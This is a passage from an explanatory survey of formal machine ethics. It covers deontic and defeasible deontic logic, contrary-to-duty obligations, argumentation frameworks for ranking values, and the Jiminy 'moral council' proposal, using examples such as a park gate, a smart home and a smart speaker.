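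Finally, suppose that someone promises to help a friend on Friday but stays at home because she can't be bothered. She has broken her promise, which nothing cancelled or outweighed, and she ought to apologise.

A machine that treats these cases alike will either fine the library reader or let the promise-breaker off.

### Why standard deontic logic fails

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. The standard version adds an operator O to classical logic, so that Op means "p is obligatory". Op is true if p holds in all the best possible worlds. Permission is defined as the absence of a prohibition, so Pp is short for ¬O¬p. Two of the axioms are:

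- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p leads to q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- **NC (no conflicts):** Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, then its opposite is not.

Exceptions produce the same contradiction as in ordinary logic, because the ban on entering the park is O¬e and the ambulance's permission to enter is ¬O¬e. Outweighed duties conflict with NC, which rules out conflicting obligations, because the promise requires going to lunch and the child's need requires missing it. A defender can reply that the logic covers only what someone ought to do all things considered, but then another method is needed to work out what that is.

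Broken duties look easier, because "Jones ought to go" and "Jones does not go" are consistent. The difficulty comes from what Jones ought to do next, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with four sentences:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | Og |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O(g → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O¬t |
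| He does not go | ¬g |

In English these are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

1. By K, Og and O(g → t) give Ot, so Jones ought to tell them.
2. By ordinary logic, ¬g → O¬t and ¬g give O¬t, so he ought not to tell them.
3. By NC, Ot gives ¬O¬t, which contradicts step 2.

Writing both conditional sentences in the same form doesn't help, because one of them then follows from another sentence in the set. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og, but so does "it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he burns their house down". If the second becomes g → Ot, it follows from ¬g, as does "if Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down".

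Giving up NC is no better, because the rest of the logic combines Ot and O¬t into O(t ∧ ¬t). Anything follows from a contradiction, and the logic makes every consequence of an obligation obligatory, so Jones ought to do everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out another odd result. The logic implies that the person who promised to help on Friday ought to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

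### Duties that apply after a violation

"If you do not keep your promise, apologise" is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning it applies because someone has violated another obligation. Fines, compensation and damage control all depend on such obligations.

Step 1 of Chisholm's derivation amounts to deontic detachment, which derives an obligation if its condition merely ought to hold. Step 2 uses factual detachment, which requires that the condition actually holds. Accepting both without restriction implies that Jones both ought and ought not to tell his neighbours, so philosophers have tended to choose one or the other.

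James Forrester's gentle murder example shows what is wrong with unrestricted factual detachment. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is in fact going to kill her, factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still leave her alone.

A common response is to require that the condition be settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. This also suggests a way to filter out duties that can no longer be met. Greedy, Reduction and Optimization already do this by rejecting any obligation that contradicts the context. Chisholm's norms can be written as (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), with the context {¬g, ⊤}. The context rules out g, so the norm (g, t) is not triggered, and all three procedures return {¬t}, which means that Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

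This advice is sensible if the last bus has gone and Jones can no longer go. But if "Jones does not go" only reports his plans for the evening, the filter removes a duty he could still perform. A machine could likewise escape its duties by entering its own predicted behaviour in the context. Designers therefore need to restrict the context to facts that the machine can no longer affect. Even then, the output contains no sign that Jones did anything wrong.

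José Carmo and Andrew Jones keep that information by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones. In the promise example, the person ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" seems to mean the same thing in both cases, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. This may matter less for a machine, since its designers could use the actual obligations to choose its actions and the ideal ones to record its failures.

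The two obligations might instead apply at different times. That works for Friday's promise and Saturday's apology, but less well for gentle murder, because Doe kills his mother and does so gently at the same moment. Similarly, if a block of flats forbids dogs but requires any dog to wear a muzzle, a tenant with an unmuzzled dog breaks both rules at once.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic can represent exceptions, outweighed duties and violations in one set of rules. A theory is a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules and > is a superiority relation that specifies which rules are stronger. There are three types of rule, which Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (2021), illustrate with a whale called Charly:

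- A **strict rule** has no exceptions. Whales are mammals.
- A **defeasible rule** supports its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mammals generally live on dry land.
- A **defeater** can block a conclusion but cannot support one. If "whales do not live on dry land" is a defeater, it stops anyone concluding that Charly lives on land, but does not establish that he lives elsewhere.

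*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) leaves out strict rules and adds obligations and permissions. The rule a ⇒ₒ b makes b obligatory when a holds, and a ⇒ₚ b permits b when a holds. An obligation rule can also end in a reparation chain. The rule a ⇒ₒ b ⊗ c makes b obligatory, and makes c obligatory if someone violates b.

To prove that q is obligatory when F does not already settle the matter, a program has to establish two things:

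1. At least one obligation rule for q applies. Its conditions must hold, and if q comes later in a chain, each earlier obligation must be in force and violated.
2. Every rule for ¬q either does not apply or is weaker than some applicable rule for q. If the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, only an obligation rule can overcome it.

The proof that q is permitted is similar, but it starts from a permissive rule and has to overcome only obligation rules for ¬q. Computation time grows linearly with the size of the theory.

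### A car, an ambulance and a fine

The park gate needs three rules:

- r₁: vehicle ⇒ₒ ¬enter ⊗ fine
- r₂: emergency ⇒ₚ enter
- r₃: cancelled ⇒ₒ ¬enter

The emergency permission is stronger than the ban (r₂ > r₁), and the rule about cancelled calls is stronger than the permission (r₃ > r₂). In each case a vehicle has entered, so F contains "vehicle" and "enter".

| Further facts | Duty to stay out? | Permission to enter? | Fine due? |
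|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emergency | No | Yes | No |
| Emergency, call cancelled | Yes | No | Yes |

For an ordinary car, r₁ applies and nothing opposes it. The driver violated the duty to stay out and so owes the fine, which is next in the chain. For an ambulance on a call, r₂ opposes the ban. The only obligation rule stronger than r₂ is r₃, which does not apply because nobody has cancelled the call. The ambulance is therefore an exception, and its crew has no duty to stay out. The fine depends on violating that duty, so the crew owes nothing.

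If the dispatcher has cancelled the call, r₃ defeats the permission and restores both the duty and the fine. The fine belongs to r₁, which is weaker than the permission, but rules for the same conclusion are applied together, so r₃ can defeat the permission while r₁ supplies the fine.

The logic handles outweighed duties less well. Suppose that the rule for lunch is promised ⇒ₒ lunch ⊗ apologise, and that a stronger rule forbids lunch when a child is choking. The program cannot prove the duty to have lunch, so it treats the chain as inapplicable and derives no duty to apologise, just as if the friend had cancelled. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up to the person they let down. To represent his view, a designer would have to write a separate rule requiring an apology whenever someone misses a promised lunch, with an exception for when the friend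 cancels.

### The same results from arguments

*A Deontic Argumentation Framework Based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) turns a variant of this logic into an argumentation system. Facts become rules without conditions. An argument is a tree with its conclusion at the root and the rules that lead to it along the branches. An argument for a duty to stay out and an argument for a permission to enter attack each other. An argument is justified if it is finite and justified arguments attack all its attackers. The calculation of justified arguments starts from the empty set, like Dung's calculation of the grounded extension.

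The framework omits the superiority relation because earlier work showed how to rewrite a theory without it and keep the same conclusions. Without this rewriting, the arguments from the ban and the emergency attack each other and neither is justified, so the framework doesn't determine what the gate should do.

For the ordinary car and the ambulance on a call, it is enough to add a condition to the ban:

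- r₁′: vehicle, ¬emergency ⇒ₒ ¬enter ⊗ fine

For the car, the facts are now "vehicle", "¬emergency" and "enter". One argument concludes that the driver had a duty to stay out. Another uses the same rule to conclude that a fine is due. Because the fine comes later in the chain, this second argument must be combined with an argument that the car did enter, a combination that Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret call an agglomeration set. Nothing attacks any of these arguments, so all of them are justified. For the ambulance, "emergency" replaces "¬emergency", so r₁′ yields no argument, and nothing attacks the argument for permission to enter. Both results match the table.

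This rewriting puts the exception back inside the ban, so the gate must now establish that there is no emergency, which it could previously assume. The printed definition of an agglomeration set also seems incomplete, because it requires an argument that the vehicle entered but not an argument that it had a duty to stay out. With the original ban, the argument for fining the ambulance would therefore be justified even while the duty remained undecided.

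### Does paying the penalty count as compliance?

Governatori and colleagues argue for reparation chains using the example of a contract that requires payment within 7 days, or else 5% interest, or else 10%. If each clause is a separate rule, a customer who pays late with 10% interest has violated two of them. If the clauses form a single chain, she has complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than if she had paid on time. Treating the clauses as a chain fits commercial contracts, in which both sides may regard interest as the price of paying late.

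A chain from a duty to the repair for violating it fits some norms badly. One example represents an Australian law as a chain from a ban on engaging in credit activities without a licence to a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. But the law also provides for up to two years in prison, which suggests that the legislature did not intend the penalty as a fee for operating without a licence. In a chain from "do not kill" to "kill gently", it would be grotesque to describe the gentle killer as partly compliant. The program can still prove the original duty after a violation, so it can record both the violation and the repair, but whether the repair is good enough has to be judged separately.

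As printed, the definition also ignores deadlines, treating an obligation as violated if its fulfilment is not among the facts. A program run on the day the invoice arrived would find no record of payment and require both rates of interest. The designer has to run the rules after each deadline or represent time explicitly.

### Weak and strong permission

An action is weakly permitted if the program cannot prove a prohibition against it. It is strongly permitted if the program can prove the permission from an explicit permissive norm. In the gate example, the ambulance has a strong permission. If no rule mentions kites, visitors have only a weak permission to fly them.

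A permission must be able to defeat an obligation without creating a new one. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a norm that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. A permissive rule or a defeater can represent this exception, because it blocks the prohibition and leaves drivers free to go straight on. A stronger obligation rule would require drivers who see the sign to make a U-turn. Two permissive rules never conflict, so someone can be permitted both to do something and not to do it.

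Only an obligation rule can overcome a permission rule. If a new ban conflicts with an existing permission and neither is ranked above the other, the program can prove neither. The permission still serves its main purpose, which is to prevent a duty to obey the ban.

An action can be weakly permitted because serious duties conflict or because no rule covers it. Suppose one rule obliges vehicles to stay out of the park, another obliges them to enter in an emergency, and neither is stronger. In an emergency, the program proves neither obligation, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. Flying a kite is also weakly permitted, because there are no rules about it. A cautious designer might let the machine act on weak permission when no norm applies but have it refer conflicts to a person.

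Permissions can also form ordered lists, in which a later permission takes effect when the program refutes the earlier ones. Governatori and colleagues use such a list for a provision of US copyright law that lets an owner choose statutory damages instead of actual damages. Under their definition, however, the owner gets permission for statutory damages only if something blocks the permission for actual damages, so choosing statutory damages is not enough, even though the law gives the owner that choice.

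### An early implementation

Dennis and Perea del Olmo implemented defeasible logic with obligations in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, and tried it on two cases.

The first was Covid-19 guidance. By default, people ought to be vaccinated and wear a mask. People with a medical reason not to be vaccinated are exempt from the first duty, and people with a mask exemption are exempt from the second. Unvaccinated people ought not to go to work or the pub, but if they are key workers, a defeater removes the duty to stay away from work. Neither Ms C nor Ms L is vaccinated, but Ms C is a key worker and is medically exempt from vaccination. The program concluded that Ms C ought to wear a mask and stay out of the pub, and that Ms L ought to get vaccinated, wear a mask, and stay away from both work and the pub. The defeater did not oblige Ms C to go to work, which is how a permission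 should behave.

The second case was Mrs A, an 88-year-old with severe anaemia and possible stomach bleeding, who refuses examination and treatment. The anaemia raises doubts about her capacity to decide. Dennis and Perea del Olmo ran three versions:

| Facts about consent | What the program says the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| No refusal recorded | Obtain consent, examine, treat, consult next of kin |
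| She refuses | The same |
| She refuses, and a living will records her refusal | Nothing |

The living will matters because under a stronger rule it counts as evidence that she was in her right mind. Dennis and Perea del Olmo conclude that separating rules from exceptions made the formalisation clearer and would make exceptions easier to add later, which is especially useful when guidance changes quickly.

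In the last result, treating Mrs A against her recorded wishes is weakly permitted, because the rule about refusing consent is a defeater. It removes the duty to treat her but doesn't create a duty to leave her alone. A defeasible rule could have prohibited the treatment. This is the reverse of the U-turn problem. Here the designers needed an obligation and wrote something closer to a permission.

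Dennis and Perea del Olmo were more concerned about sequences of actions. When no refusal was on record, the program listed obtaining consent and examining the patient as two separate duties. It did not represent that consent has to come first, or that the duty to examine depends on the patient's answer. They could have made consent a condition of the duty to examine, but in their view the duty to examine creates the duty to ask. Adding time points to the rules might solve this, but would make the rules harder for other people to understand.

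They had similar trouble with vaccine passports. The program could not derive "the government ought to introduce vaccine passports" from "the government ought to enable international travel" and "vaccine passports would enable it". They suggest that the logic should allow this inference, but it would need restrictions. Otherwise every sufficient means would be obligatory, including abolishing border checks, which would also enable travel.

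This was a modest test, since Dennis and Perea del Olmo wrote the rules and assessed the results themselves. They left for later a proof that the program could never derive both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

Later work puts more emphasis on explanation. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) still uses the standard combination of defeasible rules, defeaters and superiority, which can represent exceptions to exceptions as the gate does. Yu and Lu's *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) presents a system to help designers of autonomous vehicles justify their decisions under the law. The system links each norm to a legal or ethical principle, ranks the principles, and usually compares arguments by their last links.

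Yu and Lu keep the axiom against conflicting obligations and define permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, as in standard deontic logic. They avoid that logic's collapse by treating a contradiction between two defeasible arguments as an attack, which the ranking of principles can settle. They give exceptions no separate kind of attack, so someone who claims that a norm does not apply has to supply a norm with the opposite conclusion and a higher-ranking principle. Their reason, that people have to justify such a claim in law, is reasonable. But their approach represents the library reader and the parent of the choking child in the same way, so a designer who wants the parent to ring the friend will have to write that duty separately.

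## Where do the rankings come from, and who sets them?

Every verdict so far has depended on a ranking that somebody supplied. O'Reilly's officers have military ranks, and an audience admits the ambulance because it already puts life first. Researchers have suggested that a machine could get its ranking from a designer, the law, court decisions, moral stories, or an argument about the ranking itself. The most detailed proposal is an adviser called the Jiminy, which first used a ranking of values. Researchers later tried to design it without one.

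### Designers and legal authorities

The quickest way to set a ranking is for a designer to write it into the program. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect designers to do this with a ranking that the surrounding society accepts, so the designer still has to find such a ranking.

Lawyers have maxims for resolving conflicts between rules. Bench-Capon and Modgil list three that legal programs have used: prefer the rule from the superior source, prefer the later rule, and prefer the more specific rule. Liao and colleagues apply the first when they prioritize O'Reilly's orders by the rank of the officer who gave them. The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin extended the idea to permissions, so that once a higher authority has permitted something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it. For example, if national law lets ambulances into parks, the city cannot use its sign to keep them out.

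The maxims can contradict one another. Suppose that a national law of 1990 lets emergency vehicles drive anywhere, and a city bylaw of 2020 keeps ambulances off the lawns of one park. The national law comes from a higher authority, but the bylaw is later and more specific, so somebody has to rank the maxims. The maxims also presuppose a single legal system, but the company that makes a smart speaker and the family that buys it have no common chain of command.

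### What makes a ranking acceptable?

Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, test rankings with the principle that obliged the ant to share its food. The principle forbids putting one's own lesser values above other people's more important ones. It rules out a kind of selfishness, but it can't produce a ranking on its own, because anyone who applies it must already know that life is more important than pleasure.

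Morality may also allow more than one ranking. Suppose the ant has agreed to pay the grasshopper in food for her singing, and then the harvest fails. If the ant pays, it starves, and if it doesn't, the grasshopper starves. Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ant could justify either choice. To support breaking the agreement, they cite Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in imminent danger may take someone else's property if there is no other remedy. They point out that this would also allow the grasshopper to steal from the ant. But they do not think an ant with food to spare may refuse to pay. They conclude that morality may dictate only a partial order, which excludes some rankings without choosing among the rest.

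### Inferring a ranking from court cases and stories

Bench-Capon and Modgil look to a society's courts to find out how it ranks values. Judges often have to choose between values, so their decisions reveal a ranking. In *Pierson v Post*, for example, the court put clarity in the law above encouraging people to hunt vermin. Using such decisions in a machine assumes that the moral ranking is at least compatible with the legal one.

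One method starts with a value-based framework and the arguments that a court accepted, then searches for the audiences that would accept them too. In the insulin dispute, people who rank life first accept arguments A, B and D, and people who rank property first accept A, C and E. If a court holds only that Hal was justified (A), a program can't infer the ranking, because both audiences accept A. If the court also holds that poverty is no defence for theft (E), the program can infer that property ranks above life. A program called AGATHA forms a theory to explain many cases at once, including an order of values, and revises it to explain more cases until it can find no improvement.

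Such an order may be out of date. In *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 death penalty case, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that respect for precedent would sometimes "bow to changing values". An order can also accurately record terrible values. A program trained to explain American court decisions of the 1850s would have ranked slaveholders' property above the liberty of the people they enslaved.

Fables and parables are written to recommend an order of values, and they usually make both the values and the right choice clear. This makes them look easier to use, but their rankings can conflict. The fable of the ant puts justice above mercy, while the parable of the Prodigal Son does the reverse, so a designer has to choose between the stories before learning a ranking from them.

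Bench-Capon and Modgil reject data mining for this job because they are interested in exceptions. A program that looks for patterns across many cases will find general rules, but in law a single decision by a sufficiently senior court can create an exception.

### Priorities acquired one case at a time

The philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty base rankings on the authority of individual decisions. They borrow a model of how common-law courts follow precedent, in which nobody has to supply a complete ranking. Each decision records the considerations on both sides, the outcome and the reason for it. The decision gives that reason priority over the considerations that lost. People deciding later cases may do as they think best, provided they don't contradict an existing priority.

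A human gatekeeper at the park could create priorities like this:

1. An ambulance arrives on a call, and the only consideration against admitting it is the city's promise to residents. She opens the gate because of the emergency. The emergency now outweighs the promise.
2. Another ambulance arrives on a call while children are running a race along the path. No earlier decision covers the race, so she may keep the ambulance out and give the race as her reason. She may not give the promise as her reason, because that would reverse the first decision.
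3. During the next race, an ambulance arrives with a police escort to clear the path. She may open the gate, because the race has outweighed an emergency alone but not an emergency with an escort.

A machine could apply her priorities to new cases, and other gatekeepers could add to them. But the priorities depend on which cases happened to come up first and who decided them. A machine that meets an unfamiliar combination has no answer until someone makes another decision.

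Canavotto spoke about precedent-based reasoning in machine ethics at a seminar that Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues wrote up. WWTF, a Viennese research fund, describes a related project called AXAIS, in which researchers aim to derive complex normative information from simple decisions. They also want to automatically translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form AI systems can use.

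### Arguing about the ranking itself

Preferences can be mistaken and can conflict, so Sanjay Modgil extended Dung's frameworks to let people argue about them. In the extended version, an argument can attack an attack. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate this with two conflicting weather forecasts. Argument A is that London will be dry today because the BBC forecast sunshine, and argument B is that it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. The arguments attack each other, and there is no basis for choosing between them.

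Someone then adds argument C, that the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN. C attacks B's attack on A, not the forecast of rain itself, so B's attack fails while A's attack on B still succeeds. An opponent replies with C′, that statistics show CNN has been more accurate, which attacks A's attack on B. C and C′ also attack each other because they express opposite preferences. Finally, the opponent adds E, that statistics are a more rational basis for comparison than instinct. E attacks C's attack on C′, so C′ and B are both accepted.

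| Arguments so far | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|
| A, B | {A} and {B} |
| A, B, C | {A, C} |
| A, B, C, C′ | {A, C} and {B, C′} |
| A, B, C, C′, E | {B, C′, E} |

In a value-based framework, "life outranks property" becomes an argument that attacks every attack by a property argument on a life argument. People can then support or challenge the ranking as they would any other argument. A program can also represent each complete ranking of the values as a higher-level argument, though six values already have 720 possible rankings.

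The philosopher John Searle pointed out that preferences are more often the product of practical reasoning than an input to it. This motivated dialogue games in which rankings emerge as people defend their positions, and Modgil and Bench-Capon use the extended framework to build a new version of these games. Suppose argument X promotes life, arguments Y and Z promote property, and Y attacks X, X attacks Z and Z attacks Y. An audience accepts X whichever value it ranks higher. In an earlier version of the game, someone defending X against Y still had to commit to ranking life above property. In the new version, she claims that life ranks higher, and her opponent can only reply that property does. She then withdraws her claim and uses his. If property ranks higher, X's attack on Z fails, Z defeats Y, and X is safe. She has defended X without committing to a ranking. To defend Y, however, she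 would have to rank life higher, and her opponent would not have to agree.

The game shows which positions depend on which preferences, but the players can always argue about E as well, and then about whatever supports E. When an ambulance is outside the gate, there is no time for them to finish. The parties have to argue beforehand, or something inside the machine has to represent them.

### A smart home detects marijuana

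In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) give each stakeholder a stand-in within the machine. Together the stand-ins form a "moral council" that advises the machine as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio. If the stand-ins all agree that an action is ethical, the machine takes it. Otherwise it has to work out an agreement from their arguments.

In the main example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. There are five arguments:

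| | Argument | Source | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | This is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and then it should not call the police | Parents | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should call the police | Law | Health, legality |
| C | The company should do good to its customers and protect their privacy, so the house should not call the police | Manufacturer | Good to customers, privacy |
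| D | If the marijuana is for a medical purpose, the norm that makes it illegal does not apply | Teenager | None |
| E | The smoking is recreational | Sensors and background knowledge | None |

A and B attack each other, as do B and C. D attacks B, and E attacks D. Nothing attacks E, so every preferred extension contains E and excludes D. B then defends itself against A and C, and each of them defends itself against B. This gives two preferred extensions, {B, E}, in which the house calls the police, and {A, C, E}, in which it does not.

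Liao and colleagues choose between the extensions by comparing the values that each promotes. They assume this ranking, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, health. {B, E} promotes legality and health, while {A, C, E} promotes every value except legality.

Under the **democratic** rule, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. Legality ranks higher than every value in the second set, so the rule selects calling the police.

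Under the **elitist** rule, set A is at least as good as set B if B contains a value that ranks no higher than anything in A. Here both sets contain health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other and they tie.

When the values form a single line from highest to lowest, as they do here, the democratic rule compares the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule compares the lowest. The name "democratic" is odd, since legality alone beats everything on the other side under that rule. The elitist rule has stranger effects. The parents lose their advantage by mentioning their child's health. If they had left it out, their lowest value would have been good to customers, which outranks health, and the house would not have called the police. Ignoring values that both sides share, as disjoint weakest link does with shared norms, would not help them. The elitist rule would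 then select calling the police if the parents mentioned health, but not if they left it out.

Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to provide one when approving a system for sale, and suggest that users could set the order in a system that can't do much harm. They list two unsolved problems. Stakeholders may need another layer of argument to settle the ranking, and someone who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

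### The smart speaker, without a ranking of values

The 2023 version of the Jiminy has no global ranking of values or stakeholders, because Liao and colleagues think there may be no agreement on one. They compare stakeholders to autonomous countries, which international law does not rank. Each stakeholder submits norms, and the Jiminy checks whether their separate conclusions conflict. If so, it takes up to three steps:

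1. It combines the stakeholders' arguments in a single framework.
2. It merges their norms, which may produce new arguments.
3. It applies context-dependent rules about whose norms prevail.

Their example is a smart speaker that records its users. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway, and the recordings reveal a critical danger to society. The stakeholders have these norms:

| Stakeholder | Norm |
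|---|---|
| Law | A device that the manufacturer made should comply with the law |
| Law | A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data-protection regulation |
| User | A device that collects data should protect privacy |
| User | A device that finds a threat should report it to the authorities |
| Manufacturer | A device that finds a threat should collect data without permission |
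| Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there |

All are regulative except the last, which is constitutive.

When each is considered separately, the law requires the speaker to comply, the manufacturer requires it to collect data, and the user requires it to protect privacy. In the example, each of these conclusions conflicts with the other two.

Combining the arguments produces two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat. In the other, it protects privacy.

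Merging the norms adds an argument that no stakeholder had alone. The law's norms impose a data-protection duty on companies doing business in Norway but don't specify which companies those are. Under the manufacturer's norms, a company registered in Norway does business there. The manufacturer is registered in Norway, so the combined norms imply that it must comply with the GDPR. This argument and the argument for collecting data without permission attack each other.

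Merging makes agreement harder in this case because there are now three extensions. In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR duty with a legal permission not to protect privacy. The manufacturer's definition then triggers the permission, which defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. One extension remains, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

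**Applying the selection rules** settles the original example. There are three rules:

- If the device collects user data, the law's norms prevail over the manufacturer's.
- If it has found a critical danger, the law's norms prevail over the user's.
- If there is no such danger, the user's norms prevail over the law's.

The first two rules apply, so the argument for complying with the law defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. No remaining argument defeats the one for reporting the threat.

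| Stage | What the speaker ought to do |
|---|---|
| Combined arguments | Collect data and report, *or* protect privacy |
| Merged norms | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report, *or* collect data and report, *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| Selection rules | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

If the speaker knew that there was no danger, the third rule would apply instead. The speaker would then protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but the general duty to comply with the law would be overridden. This odd result arises because the example treats complying with the law and protecting privacy as incompatible, even though the GDPR is a privacy law.

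### A ranking hidden in the conflicts

The table of norms does not show which conclusions conflict. Someone has to specify this, and the Jiminy allows a conflict to run in one direction only. Between the user's two norms, for example, protecting privacy attacks reporting the threat, but not the reverse. The user's framework therefore accepts privacy and rejects reporting before the Jiminy uses any ranking.

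Liao and colleagues also describe a simpler method that looks for the largest consistent sets of norms and ignores the direction of conflicts. It gives the user two options, privacy or reporting. The argumentation method leaves only privacy, so the direction of a single conflict has the same effect as ranking privacy above reporting.

A second one-way conflict has a larger effect. Collecting data without permission attacks complying with the law, but not vice versa, so neither extension at the first step includes the duty to comply with the law. If the conflict ran both ways, there would be a third extension, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat.

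The selection rules can reverse the second conflict, because they rank the law above the manufacturer, but they can't reverse the first, because both norms belong to the user and the rules only compare different stakeholders. A user who cares more about public safety would have to add a permission to disregard privacy when there is a threat. The user would have to see the list of conflicts, which all the stakeholders share, to know this was necessary. Each stakeholder is responsible for its own norms, but Liao and colleagues don't make any of them responsible for the list. Anyone who audits a Jiminy should check the list as carefully as the selection rules.

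### Would voting be better?

Both versions of the proposal reject majority rule, without much argument. Their examples suggest some reasons.

In the smart home, the parents and the manufacturer oppose calling the police and only the law supports it, so a vote would go two to one against calling them. Many people would prefer that outcome to the one the democratic rule selects. But the result of a vote depends on how the stakeholders are counted. Adding the police and the school as voters might reverse it, and Liao and colleagues note that broad groups can be subdivided, for example into owners and people who lease. Argumentation is not sensitive to the number of stakeholders who make the same argument. If a second stakeholder repeats B, the framework gains a copy of B but no new outcome.

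Voting on conclusions also loses information about reasons. In the smart speaker example, each stakeholder begins with a different conclusion, so there is no majority. None of them alone supports complying with the GDPR or reporting the threat, yet the Jiminy recommends both. Recommending GDPR compliance is a clear advantage over voting, because the law was meant to impose this duty and the manufacturer's definition shows that it applies. The recommendation to report is harder to defend. The law has no norm about reporting, and the speaker reports its user to the authorities because of a norm that the user ranked below privacy.

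Stakeholders could instead vote on the ranking of values, but pairwise majorities can form a cycle. Suppose that they rank three values as follows:

| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Autonomy | Health | Legality |
| Law | Legality | Autonomy | Health |
| Manufacturer | Health | Legality | Autonomy |

If two of three voters put autonomy above health, two put health above legality, and two put legality above autonomy, majority voting on each pair produces a cycle. A cycle is not a ranking, so it can't serve as an audience. Other voting methods avoid cycles but have different faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method that always produces a ranking from the voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. These include that no single voter dictates the result and that the order of two options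 depends only on how voters rank those two.

Voting on reasons has a similar problem. Suppose one stakeholder believes that the teenager broke the law and that the house should report lawbreaking. A second believes only that the teenager broke the law, and a third believes only that the house should report lawbreaking. A majority accepts each claim, but only the first stakeholder accepts that the house should report the teenager.

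A stakeholder could also manipulate the Jiminy by leaving out a definition. In the smart speaker example, the law's data-protection duty applies only because the manufacturer supplied the definition of doing business in Norway. If the manufacturer had left it out, the final recommendation would have been to comply with the law and report the threat, with no mention of the GDPR. The law could supply its own definitions, but whoever writes its norms would have to notice the gap. Liao and colleagues suggested in 2019 that techniques from social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences fairly, may help to detect incentives for this kind of manipulation.

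### Who writes the selection rules?

The selection rules determine how the smart speaker behaves. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given but suggest that some could come from private international law, which determines which country's law applies to a cross-border dispute. Each country has its own rules for making that choice, but a Jiminy has only one set, so whoever writes it has considerable power over the stakeholders.

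These rules are still an improvement on a global ranking. "When lives are in danger, the law prevails over the user" is a narrower claim than "legality outranks privacy", and people who disagree about the second may accept the first. The rules also apply only if the first two steps fail. Liao and colleagues suggest that stakeholders in sensitive applications could agree to accept the first step that removes all conflicts, so that the Jiminy favours some stakeholders over others only when necessary.

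In self-driving cars and other urgent applications, the Jiminy could run until a deadline and return its best recommendation so far. Each step can greatly increase the number of candidate extensions, so the Jiminy may not reach the last step in time. If it stopped after the first step in the smart speaker example, neither option would include the duty to comply with the law.

A selection rule can itself cause a dispute. If the law prevails whenever a situation is life-threatening, the authorities have a reason to classify situations as life-threatening. Liao and colleagues therefore require the classification to be acceptable before the Jiminy uses any resulting priority. In their illustration, a rival classification attacks the self-serving one, which fails because it does not attack back. If the two attacked each other, both would be acceptable at this stage, and the self-serving one would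 survive as one of two possible outcomes. This protection therefore also depends on which classification attacks which.

Ties can remain after all three steps. The speaker's rules rank the law above the manufacturer and the user, but do not rank those two against each other. If the law had no relevant norms, the Jiminy would be left with a tie between the manufacturer's demand for data and the user's demand for privacy. Liao and colleagues mention two ways to proceed. The Jiminy could recommend the obligations from a largest possible group of extensions that do not conflict. There may be several such groups, and Liao and colleagues give no general method for choosing among them. Or the Jiminy could impose no constraint, leaving the machine to follow its ordinary program, which the manufacturer wrote.

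## Which ethical theories can these formalisms express?

People who agree that life outranks privacy may still disagree about what makes an act right. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, deontologists by whether it conforms to moral rules, and virtue ethicists by the character it shows. Bench-Capon (2020), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, compares what a designer would have to build under each theory. He requires only that the machine behave in ways people would consider ethical in a human, so the theory guides the designer and the machine needs no moral motives.

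His test case is again the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, with each insect free to work or play in summer.

### Consequentialism

A consequentialist machine needs a state graph, a function that scores outcomes, and a procedure that searches for them. Chess programs have the same parts, so Bench-Capon considers such a machine quite feasible.

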